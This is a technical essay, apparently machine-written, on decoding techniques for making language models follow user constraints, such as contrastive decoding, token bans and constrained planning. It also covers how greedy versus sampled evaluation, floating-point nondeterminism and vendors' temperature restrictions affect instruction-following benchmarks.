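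$$P_{\text{new}}(v) \propto P_{\text{with}}(v)\left(\frac{P_{\text{with}}(v)}{P_{\text{without}}(v)}\right)^{a}.$$

A token gains if the instruction made it more likely and loses if the instruction made it less likely. The number $a$ sets the strength of the effect. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a token's log-probability is its score minus a constant that is the same for every token. The constants therefore don't affect the comparison, which leaves a simple rule for the scores:

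$$s_{\text{new}}(v) = (1+a)\,s_{\text{with}}(v) - a\,s_{\text{without}}(v).$$

At $a = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. Suppose there are two possible answers, with these scores:

| | Familiar answer | Compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the constraint | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Without the constraint | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| New score at a = 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 2.25 |

Greedy decoding selects the familiar answer under the ordinary scores, but under the new scores it selects the answer that meets the constraint. Adding the constraint to the prompt cut the familiar answer's lead by 3.5, from 4.0 to 0.5, and the method subtracts a further $a$ times 3.5. The new lead is $0.5 - 3.5a$, so any $a$ above 1/7 reverses the order.

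The method can only amplify an effect the instruction already has. If the constraint had left the familiar answer's lead at 4.0, no value of $a$ would help, and if it had increased the lead, the method would increase it further. Context-aware decoding would therefore mainly help with the 40% of failures in Rana's forbidden-word experiments where the instruction had lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

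Changing the answer might also take a large $a$. In Rana's high-pressure failures, the average probabilities were 0.94 without the instruction and 0.86 with it. For a prompt with those probabilities, $a$ would have to be about 1.9 to change the answer, if all the other tokens counted as a single rival. Most experiments use values from 0.5 to 1.

### Tests on instructions

Shi and colleagues tested the method on MemoTrap, a set of prompts like the "heavy" quotation from the McKenzie contest. In one, the model has to write a quote that ends in "early" and begins "Better late than". The second set of scores came from the opening of the quote alone, without the instruction. Both sets of answers came from greedy decoding, so only the scores differed:

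| Model | Correct endings, ordinary scores | Correct endings, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 23.8% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1% | 57.3% |
| OPT-30B | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0% | 88.7% |

These models are from 2023 or earlier, and only FLAN-T5 had been trained to follow instructions, but the result is good evidence that greedy decoding does not have to produce the memorised answer. In many of LLaMA-13B's failures, the instruction had evidently made the right ending more likely, but not enough to make it the most likely. The model still failed on 43% of the prompts after the correction.

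*Classifier-free guidance* is the same formula under another name. It comes from image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. They write the rule as

$$s_{\text{new}}(v) = s_{\text{without}}(v) + \gamma\,\big(s_{\text{with}}(v) - s_{\text{without}}(v)\big),$$

which is context-aware decoding with $\gamma = 1 + a$. Like a low temperature, it usually concentrates probability on fewer tokens, but Sanchez and colleagues found that it also reorders the leading ones.

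They also replaced the prompt without the instruction with a *negative prompt*, which contains either a description of what to avoid or the model's default instruction. In one test, people compared pairs of answers from a small chatbot told to write in a certain tone, such as sad or enthusiastic. At $\gamma = 3$, they judged that the guided answer followed that instruction better 75% of the time, and they rated the two answers about equally relevant to the user's question. The guided answers became less relevant at $\gamma = 4$ and above.

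Later studies tried this on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on rules that a program can check, such as limits on length. The share of answers that followed every rule rose from 66.6% to 77.2% at the best of ten strengths. They also wrote 239 test conversations by hand, about half of which included a list of banned words. The pass rate on these rose from 51.9% to at most 57.7%, which could be chance because the margins of error are about 6 points either way.

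Mu and colleagues then trained the same model further on examples of good and bad compliance with system prompts. This raised the first score to 84.0% without guidance, and guidance added at most 1.1 points. The further training therefore improved the score more than guidance alone had.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, ran five open models at temperature zero and subtracted the scores under a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". On checkable rules, setting $a = 1$ raised every model's strict score, by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. The paper reports an average gain of 5.2 points, but its results table gives 3.1. At $a = 2$, four of the five models did worse than with no correction.

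The effects were much larger for instructions that opposed the models' training. When told to answer as a weak student, Qwen2.5-14B still solved 91% of a set of school maths problems. Its score fell to 31.5% at $a = 1$ and 11% at $a = 2$, closer to what the instruction asked for. But $a = 2$ also damaged the model's ability to solve the problems, as its score when told to answer as a strong student fell from 92.5% to 75.5%.

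In another test, the models had to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. At $a = 1$, Llama 3.1 8B refused 60.6% of plainly off-topic questions, up from 17.9%, but it answered only 72.5% of the legitimate ones, down from 98.9%. Dong and colleagues describe the rate of answering legitimate questions as stable, though it fell in all five models in their table.

Dong and colleagues got better results with a negative prompt. They instead subtracted the scores for an assistant that "answers every question regardless of your role", and raised $a$ to 3. Llama then refused 62.8% of the off-topic questions and still answered 96.2% of the legitimate ones. But it refused only 4.8% of disguised off-topic questions, so the correction hardly helped when the model didn't classify the question as off-topic.

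### When the model was already right

Context-aware decoding favours tokens whose scores rise with the context, even when ordinary greedy decoding would already give the right answer. Suppose the right answer scores 5.0 both with and without a document, while a wrong one scores 4.0 with it and 1.0 without. Greedy decoding chooses the right answer. At $a = 0.5$, context-aware decoding leaves the right answer at 5.0 but raises the wrong one to 5.5, so it chooses the wrong one.

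*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports errors of this kind under greedy decoding. Tao and Agrawal asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a sentence saying that it was Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly without the sentence, and did so again when given the sentence with ordinary decoding. With context-aware decoding, it named Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

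In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) separately measured the effects of the passage in a prompt and the directive, the sentence that tells the model to use the passage. They either replaced the passage with one from another question or reversed the directive to tell the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Across six models, replacing the passage moved the log-probabilities of the model's answers a median of about 22 times as far as reversing the directive. Much of the success of context-aware decoding on documents may therefore be weak evidence that it helps models follow instructions.

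They then compared several corrections. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to ordinary sampling:

| What the correction contrasts | Passages that contradict the model's memory | Passages that agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and directive together (context-aware decoding) | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| Directive only | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Passage and directive, with separate strengths | +7.2 | +0.8 |

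When the passage agreed with the model's memory, context-aware decoding got 7.1% of the answers wrong that ordinary sampling had got right, compared with 3.7% for the version with separate strengths. Contrasting the directive alone kept most of the benefit and did no overall harm. This makes sense because both directives lead to the same answer when the passage and the model's memory agree, so there is little difference to exaggerate.

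Decoding methods that strengthen the effect of one part of the prompt can weaken the effect of another. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) studies questions about images, with an instruction to abstain when the model can't tell the answer. Some decoders take the model's token scores with the real image and subtract its scores with a distorted image or no image, so that the model relies more on the real one. But the instruction to abstain can have a stronger effect with the distorted image, and subtracting those scores then makes the model less likely to abstain on the real one.

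### Correcting only some tokens

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tried to limit the damage by applying the full contrast only to tokens that seem to involve a conflict. Their method, COIECD, measures how surprising a token is given the context, and compares this with the model's average uncertainty without the context. Tokens outside a certain range count as conflicting. If $g(v) = \log P_{\text{with}}(v) - \log P_{\text{without}}(v)$, the new score is

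$$s_{\text{new}}(v) = \begin{cases} \log P_{\text{with}}(v) + a\,g(v) & \text{if } v \text{ counts as conflicting,} \\ \log P_{\text{without}}(v) + a\,g(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line is context-aware decoding. At $a = 1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the second line reduces to $\log P_{\text{with}}(v)$, which is ordinary decoding with the context.

COIECD's test for conflict reduces to a comparison of token probabilities, because the average uncertainty is the same for every token at a given step and cancels out of the published formula. With the published settings, the leading tokens count as conflicting only if the second most likely token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability. In the worked example, the two answers have probabilities of 62% and 38%, so the correction applies and greedy decoding complies. But if the forbidden word has a probability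 of 86%, as in Rana's average high-pressure failure, no other token can have more than 14%, which is less than a quarter of 86%. COIECD would then detect no conflict because the model is so confident, and would not prevent the violation.

Yuan and colleagues tested COIECD on questions about supplied passages, using greedy decoding. With a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model, context-aware decoding lowered the share of exact answers on ordinary questions from 46.0% to 38.9%, while COIECD raised it to 48.8%. With LLaMA2-13B, the three results were within a percentage point of each other. COIECD and context-aware decoding had nearly the same average score on the newer models Lee and colleagues tested, so COIECD's advantage seems to depend on the model.

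All these corrections require more computation than changing the temperature. The model has to process two versions of the prompt at every step, or three with Lee and colleagues' method, and processing two roughly doubles the computation. The corrections also need the scores for every possible token, which many commercial services don't provide. Tao and Agrawal, for example, couldn't run them on GPT-5.2. Most people who use a commercial chatbot can therefore change the prompt, and sometimes the temperature, but can't use these decoders.

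### Banning words outright

A more direct approach is to set a forbidden token's score to minus infinity, which gives it zero probability at any temperature. But users forbid words, which are harder to block because a single word can match several tokens, and a model may also build it from smaller ones.

Candussio and colleagues compared two solutions in their Taboo study. The first bans a fixed list of tokens, set before the model starts generating. The list includes any token that is the start of a forbidden word's stem or that starts with the whole stem. This also blocks words that aren't forbidden. For example, banning "Paris" would require banning the token "Par", which the model might use to write "Parmesan".

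The second lets the model finish each word and then compares the word's stem with the forbidden ones. If it matches one, the program deletes the word, bans its first token at that position only, and lets the model continue. This avoids most of the accidental bans, but takes extra computation whenever the program deletes a word.

These are the shares of descriptions that followed the rules of the game:

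| Model | Instruction in the prompt | Fixed list of tokens | Whole-word check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The bans helped the two weaker set-ups, but gpt-oss-20b with reasoning did better with only the instruction. Nearly all the failures under a ban occurred because the description contained the word it was supposed to describe. The prompt didn't explicitly rule this out, and the ban covered only the five related words on the card. When a ban blocks the most natural words, the best remaining word sometimes breaks a different rule.

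Candussio and colleagues measured the quality of each description by giving it to a model and checking whether the start of the target word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. When Gemma both wrote and judged the descriptions, it was for 17.0% of cards with the whole-word check and 11.3% with the prompt alone. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the figures were 8.8% and 3.6%. The researchers suggest that the whole-word check pushed the model towards more precise paraphrases, whereas the prompt alone made it overly cautious.

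Some of that gain may be spurious, though. It amounts to only 10 or 11 of the 194 cards, and seven of Gemma's descriptions under the whole-word check broke the rules, mostly by including the target word, which makes it easy to guess.

### A correction with the same habits

A ban of this kind checks only the next token or word. Some methods also estimate whether the rest of the answer can satisfy the constraint. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that do household tasks. Its decoder multiplies each token's probability by the estimated probability that a plan continuing from that token will meet every requirement, such as opening the dishwasher before putting a plate in it. A token that no valid plan can follow gets a probability of zero.

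They first enforced only the format of the plans, under greedy decoding. On one set of tasks, 97.3% of Llama 3 8B's plans then ran without an error, but only 1.4% achieved their goal, down from 21.3% with no constraint. The model tended to write the shortest plan that had a valid form. On a related set, where it had to list the intermediate goals for turning on a light, it listed only that the person was next to the light, which was already true. With the full method, Llama achieved the goal in 90.4% of the first set of tasks.

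The estimate of future success comes from a small statistical model trained on plans that Llama writes without constraints, so the correction carries over some of Llama's habits. Some tasks require the actions SLEEP or PLUGIN, but neither appeared once in about 100 million tokens of Llama's plans. The small model therefore gave these actions almost no weight, which made the language model less likely to choose them even when the constraints required them. Generating the training plans at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.1 made them much more varied, but the missing actions still didn't appear.

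A guide that treats all actions alike doesn't have this bias. It achieved the goal in 90.7% of tasks, compared with 90.4% for the learned guide. On three other sets of tasks, each guide was sometimes ahead, by up to 5 points. The bias therefore did little practical harm here, perhaps because the hard constraints already excluded most bad plans. It could do more harm in a correction without such constraints. For example, a guide trained on a model's usual programs might steer the model away from an unfamiliar library that the user asked for.

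### Rules that a decoder can enforce

A decoder can guarantee that its output follows a rule if a program can tell, from the text so far, which next tokens would make a violation unavoidable. This covers forbidden words, fixed formats and required sequences of steps. Yidou-Weng and colleagues' method works only for rules that a program can track with a fixed amount of memory, which excludes, for example, arbitrary arithmetic. The guarantee also applies only to the rule as the programmer wrote it. For one of their benchmarks, the encoded rules rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans.

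A decoder can partly enforce a ban on a library. Blocking the name "urllib" would have prevented the violations in Tang's follow-up test, but a program can also load a library indirectly or use another library that depends on it. A ban on a calculation is harder to enforce. Blocking "5/9" in the temperature-conversion task from *CreativeBench* would not have stopped the model's actual answer, which multiplied by 1/3 + 2/9.

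No list of tokens can enforce the instruction "use a different proof", because two different proofs of a theorem can share nearly all their vocabulary, and the same proof can be written in entirely different words. Whether a proof is new depends on how its steps fit together, which may not be clear until it is finished. A person or another model could read the finished proof, reject it if it used the familiar idea, and ask for another. Context-aware decoding could also amplify the instruction, since it needs only the prompt with and without that instruction, but it adjusts one token at a time and can't guarantee that the proof will be different, or even valid.

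## What a temperature-zero score says about instruction following

Testing whether a new prompt, a ban or a corrected decoder makes a model follow instructions better requires running the model and counting how often it complies. Many researchers do this with one greedy answer per prompt. That answer shows whether choosing the top-ranked token at each step produces a result that meets the constraint, but not how often the model would comply at another temperature.

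On any one prompt, the greedy result is simply a pass or a fail. If a model breaks the rule on 25 of 100 prompts, it doesn't follow that each prompt carries a 25% risk. These two invented sets of prompts have the same averages and little else in common:

| Prompts | Greedy violation rate | Violation rate at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 on which the model always breaks the rule, 75 on which it never does | 25% | 25% |
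| 100 on which it breaks the rule in a quarter of samples, including 25 on which it also does so with greedy decoding | 25% | 25% |

In the first set, the choice of decoder doesn't change the result for any prompt, and asking again doesn't help with the 25 prompts that fail. In the second set, greedy decoding raises the risk of a noncompliant answer from 25% to 100% on 25 prompts and lowers it to zero on the other 75. Sampling three answers to any prompt in the second set gives at least one compliant answer 98% of the time.

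### The case for one greedy answer

Greedy decoding takes little compute because each prompt needs only one output. It also gives every research group the same rule for choosing tokens, so groups don't have to agree on a temperature and can't report the best of several random runs. When a researcher rewrites a prompt and the greedy answer changes, random sampling can't be the cause.

Greedy decoding removes the noise from running the same prompts twice, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, has 541 prompts (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*). If a model passes 80% of them, the 95% margin of error for a fresh set of similar prompts is about 3.4 percentage points either way. The margin is the same for greedy answers as for one random answer per prompt, because in both cases each prompt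 contributes a single pass or fail. Averaging several samples per prompt can narrow the margin but requires more computation.

A more serious objection is that the greedy answer may be unlike most of the answers the model would give. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, examined this separately for each question, giving four open models problems in coding, maths and theory of mind (working out what one person thinks another believes). They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of at least 16 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

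Nearly all the questions fell into two groups. In one, the model solved the question reliably near temperature zero and less often as the temperature rose. In the other, it failed near zero, did best at some higher temperature, and then got worse. The second group included many easy questions, on which a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong answer that it would otherwise have given every time. (The lowest temperature was 0.075, so the result at exactly zero rests on the argument that a model without randomness either solves a question or doesn't.)

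None of these questions included an instruction that conflicts with a learned habit, but the same thing should happen when a forbidden opening is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. A greedy test would count that prompt as a failure, just like a prompt on which the model breaks the rule in every sample.

### Choosing a single temperature

If temperature zero can mislead, a researcher might look for one better setting. Orly and colleagues compared a single temperature with a mixture of temperatures when a model gets $K$ attempts at a question and needs only one correct answer. Each fixed temperature did about 10% worse than the best mixture for at least some values of $K$. Much of that gap disappeared when they let the single temperature depend on $K$.

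Their explanation is that most questions hardly affect the choice. If a model solves a question with probability $P$ in one attempt, the gain from adding attempts is

$$\frac{d}{dK}\Big[1-(1-P)^K\Big] = -(1-P)^K \ln(1-P).$$

For a given $K$, this is largest when $K = -1/\ln(1-P)$. With ten attempts, the questions that matter most are those the model solves about 10% of the time. It will almost certainly solve much easier questions and fail much harder ones at any temperature. The best temperature therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make.

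Their measure also suits a user who can check the answers and keep a good one, but a user with a rule usually needs every answer to follow it. If a model complies 80% of the time, ten attempts will almost certainly include a compliant answer, but the chance that all ten comply is only 11%. A temperature tuned to produce at least one good answer may therefore be a poor choice when every answer has to comply.

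### Why greedy answers still vary

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same prompt can produce different answers. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

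The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In one of the company's examples, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up those additions. A user's scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then differ.

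Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a program for running open models.

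The effect on benchmark scores can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, with the usual 16-bit format called BF16:

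| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH500 | Easy coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The largest figure, 9 points on AIME 2024, amounts to fewer than three problems because the test has only 30. On the larger tests, the variation was 1 or 2 points, which is still about the size of many of the temperature effects researchers have looked for. Storing numbers with 32 bits reduced the standard deviation to less than 0.4 points on all these tests. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

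Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how the processor schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab attributes it to changing batch size instead, and rejects the scheduling explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same hardware gives identical results every time. The results from the 12 set-ups fit both explanations, because changing the batch size and hardware also changed anything that depends on them.

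Whether rounding can change a model's compliance with a user constraint depends on how close the competing tokens are in probability. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it chose "have". Rounding could thus overturn a lead of nearly 6 points, but it would be very unlikely to displace a forbidden word with a probability of 86%, the average in Rana's high-pressure failures. Greedy tests with one-word answers should therefore be fairly stable. Long programs are more sensitive to rounding, because a harmless change near the beginning can lead the model to a different design, which may or may not use the banned library.

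Repeating a greedy run also doesn't estimate the model's probabilities the way sampling does. If "Queens" and "New York City" were nearly tied, sampling at $T = 1$ would have chosen "New York City" far more often than eight times in 1,000. The 992-to-8 split mostly reflects how often the server's conditions changed which answer scored higher.

### What benchmarks and companies actually use

Instruction-following benchmarks have no standard temperature. IFEval, for example, supplies prompts and a program that checks the answers, but whoever runs it chooses the decoding settings. Published settings range from greedy decoding on FollowBench to a temperature of 1 on NeoCoder, and some papers report none. Without the settings, readers cannot tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models and how much comes from the decoding.

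How a benchmark adds up its results can matter more. Purpura and colleagues built MOSAIC, a set of 4,000 requests for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. Each request has up to 20 rules, with an average of 10.5, compared with 1.54 in IFEval. They describe their score for a prompt as an estimate of how many answers will comply perfectly, but the formula gives the share of rules that an answer follows. If a model followed each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently, it would score 95%, but only about 60% of its answers would follow all ten. Few of the rules seem likely to conflict with a strong learned habit. For example, one limits sentences to 25 words, and another asks for short paragraphs. A model could do well on these rules and still revert to a library that the user has banned.

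Companies have been moving away from temperature zero. For Gemini 3, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning. Roush and colleagues also found loops under greedy decoding in much smaller models. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a user of Google's developer forum disputes the advice, complaining that at 1.0 the model changes code that nobody asked it to change. This is one person's impression, but it doesn't contradict Google's warning, because a lower temperature could make a model reason worse and also keep it closer to the request.

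Users can no longer set the temperature on several newer models. Google states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting, and that future generations will return an error if a request includes one. The company says these changes apply to all later Gemini releases, so they should cover Gemini 4 Carbon, which became generally available in November 2026 according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

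Anthropic's models have also stopped letting users adjust the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported and ignored for Claude Opus 4.7. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that this model, the version before the current one, requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset. According to LiteLLM, a similar tool for developers, any other value returns an error. OpenAI's latest models reportedly no longer offer the setting either.

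A temperature-zero result may therefore describe a system that nobody can use. Claude Fable 5.1 requires a temperature of 1.0, so if it goes back to a banned library, greedy decoding isn't the cause. A greedy score from an older or open model wouldn't show how often Fable does this. The score is still relevant to people who run open models on their own hardware, because they can choose greedy decoding.

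Settings that a service silently ignores can mislead researchers. Someone who sends the same prompts to Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperatures 0 and 1 will get both sets of answers from the same process and may wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect. Researchers can check for this by repeating one open-ended prompt many times at each setting. If the answers vary as widely at 0 as at 1, the service probably ignored the setting.

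Other restrictions make the causes of reversion harder to study. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that developers can't switch off Fable's reasoning, so nobody outside the company can compare the model with and without it. Anthropic and Google also reject requests that supply the first words of the model's reply. Researchers used to supply those words to see how an opening affects the rest of an answer, as Nguyen and colleagues did with "Okay" and "To" in small open models.

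Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction, instead of using a low temperature, "to improve determinism". That may well make answers more uniform, but it relies on the model following the rules, which is what an instruction-following test is meant to measure.

### A test that could separate the three views

Testing how temperature affects reversion requires a model that actually accepts different temperatures and tasks on which that model has a strong habit. For example, a test could use 200 programming tasks, each of which bans the library the model would normally use.

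The researcher first runs every task without the ban, at the same temperatures as the main test, to check that the habit exists. Suppose the model uses the library in 90% of greedy programs and 75% of sampled ones without the ban, and in 20% and 12% with it. The 8-point gap under the ban partly reflects the higher starting rate in greedy programs. Relative to those starting rates, the ban reduced library use by 78% in greedy programs and 84% in sampled ones, a gap of 6 points.

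A feasibility check comes next, and the researcher keeps only the tasks that the same model can solve with a named alternative.

In the main test, the researcher gives the model each task with the ban and collects one greedy program, plus 16 random ones at each of three temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Including the baseline, this produces 19,600 programs, compared with 400 for greedy decoding alone. The researcher scores violations of the ban separately from faulty programs. A few repeated greedy runs would show how much of any difference could come from rounding.

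The comparison has to be between one greedy program and the average result for a single random one, so that both methods produce the same number of outputs. Counting any violation among 16 samples as a failure would make sampling look far worse than it is, and picking the best of 16 would make it look far better, as in the summaries that Joshi and colleagues tested.

The three views then predict different results for individual tasks:

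| View | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding favours the memorised answer | On many tasks, the greedy program breaks the ban but most random ones comply |
| The scores settle the outcome before decoding | On nearly every task, the model breaks the ban almost always or almost never, at every temperature |
| Low temperature protects constraints | On many tasks, the greedy program complies but a noticeable share of random ones break the ban |

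Tasks of all three kinds may well appear in the same test, and their effects could cancel out in the average. Counting the tasks that fit each pattern would show how common each pattern is and whether it correlates with something measurable, such as program length or the strength of the habit. For one-word answers from open models, a researcher can skip most of the sampling and read the forbidden word's probability directly, as Rana did.

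### How many samples are enough

Sixteen samples per task are enough to tell a model that almost always complies from one that usually doesn't, but not to show that violations are rare. If the true violation rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

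| Samples without a violation | Highest violation rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A model that breaks a ban one time in six could still produce 16 clean programs in a row. For larger samples with no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is close to 3 divided by the number of samples. This calculation doesn't apply to repeated greedy runs, because they mostly return the same answer and so aren't independent samples.

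The limit applies to a single task, and estimating the average across tasks takes far fewer samples per task. If all 200 tasks had 16 clean samples each, the average violation rate would be at most about 0.1%. Any one task could still have a much higher rate, which matters to a user who sends that request every day.

Comparing two temperatures takes more data than most studies have collected. A researcher would need about 1,100 independent outputs at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 25% to 20%. Using the same tasks at both temperatures reduces that number, and the size of the reduction depends on how consistently the model treats each task. Extra samples from the same few tasks help less than new tasks, since repeating a task adds no information if the model always breaks the ban on it.

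### When a greedy score is enough

A greedy score is the right measure if the application will also use greedy decoding, with the same model on similar hardware. Yuan and colleagues recommend either using 32-bit precision for a single greedy run or sampling repeatedly and reporting error bars. A team can also run the same greedy tests before and after an update to check whether the update broke anything, as long as it treats small changes as possible rounding effects.

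For short answers, one greedy output is often a reasonable guide to the model's most probable answer, as it was for Fouilhé and colleagues' city names and Rana's one-word answers. A greedy test is also a quick way to find prompts that need closer study. If a model fails at temperature zero, sampling can show whether the familiar answer is slightly or far more probable than the alternatives. Prompts that pass also need sampling if a rare violation would do real harm, because one compliant greedy output is consistent with almost any violation rate at $T = 1$.
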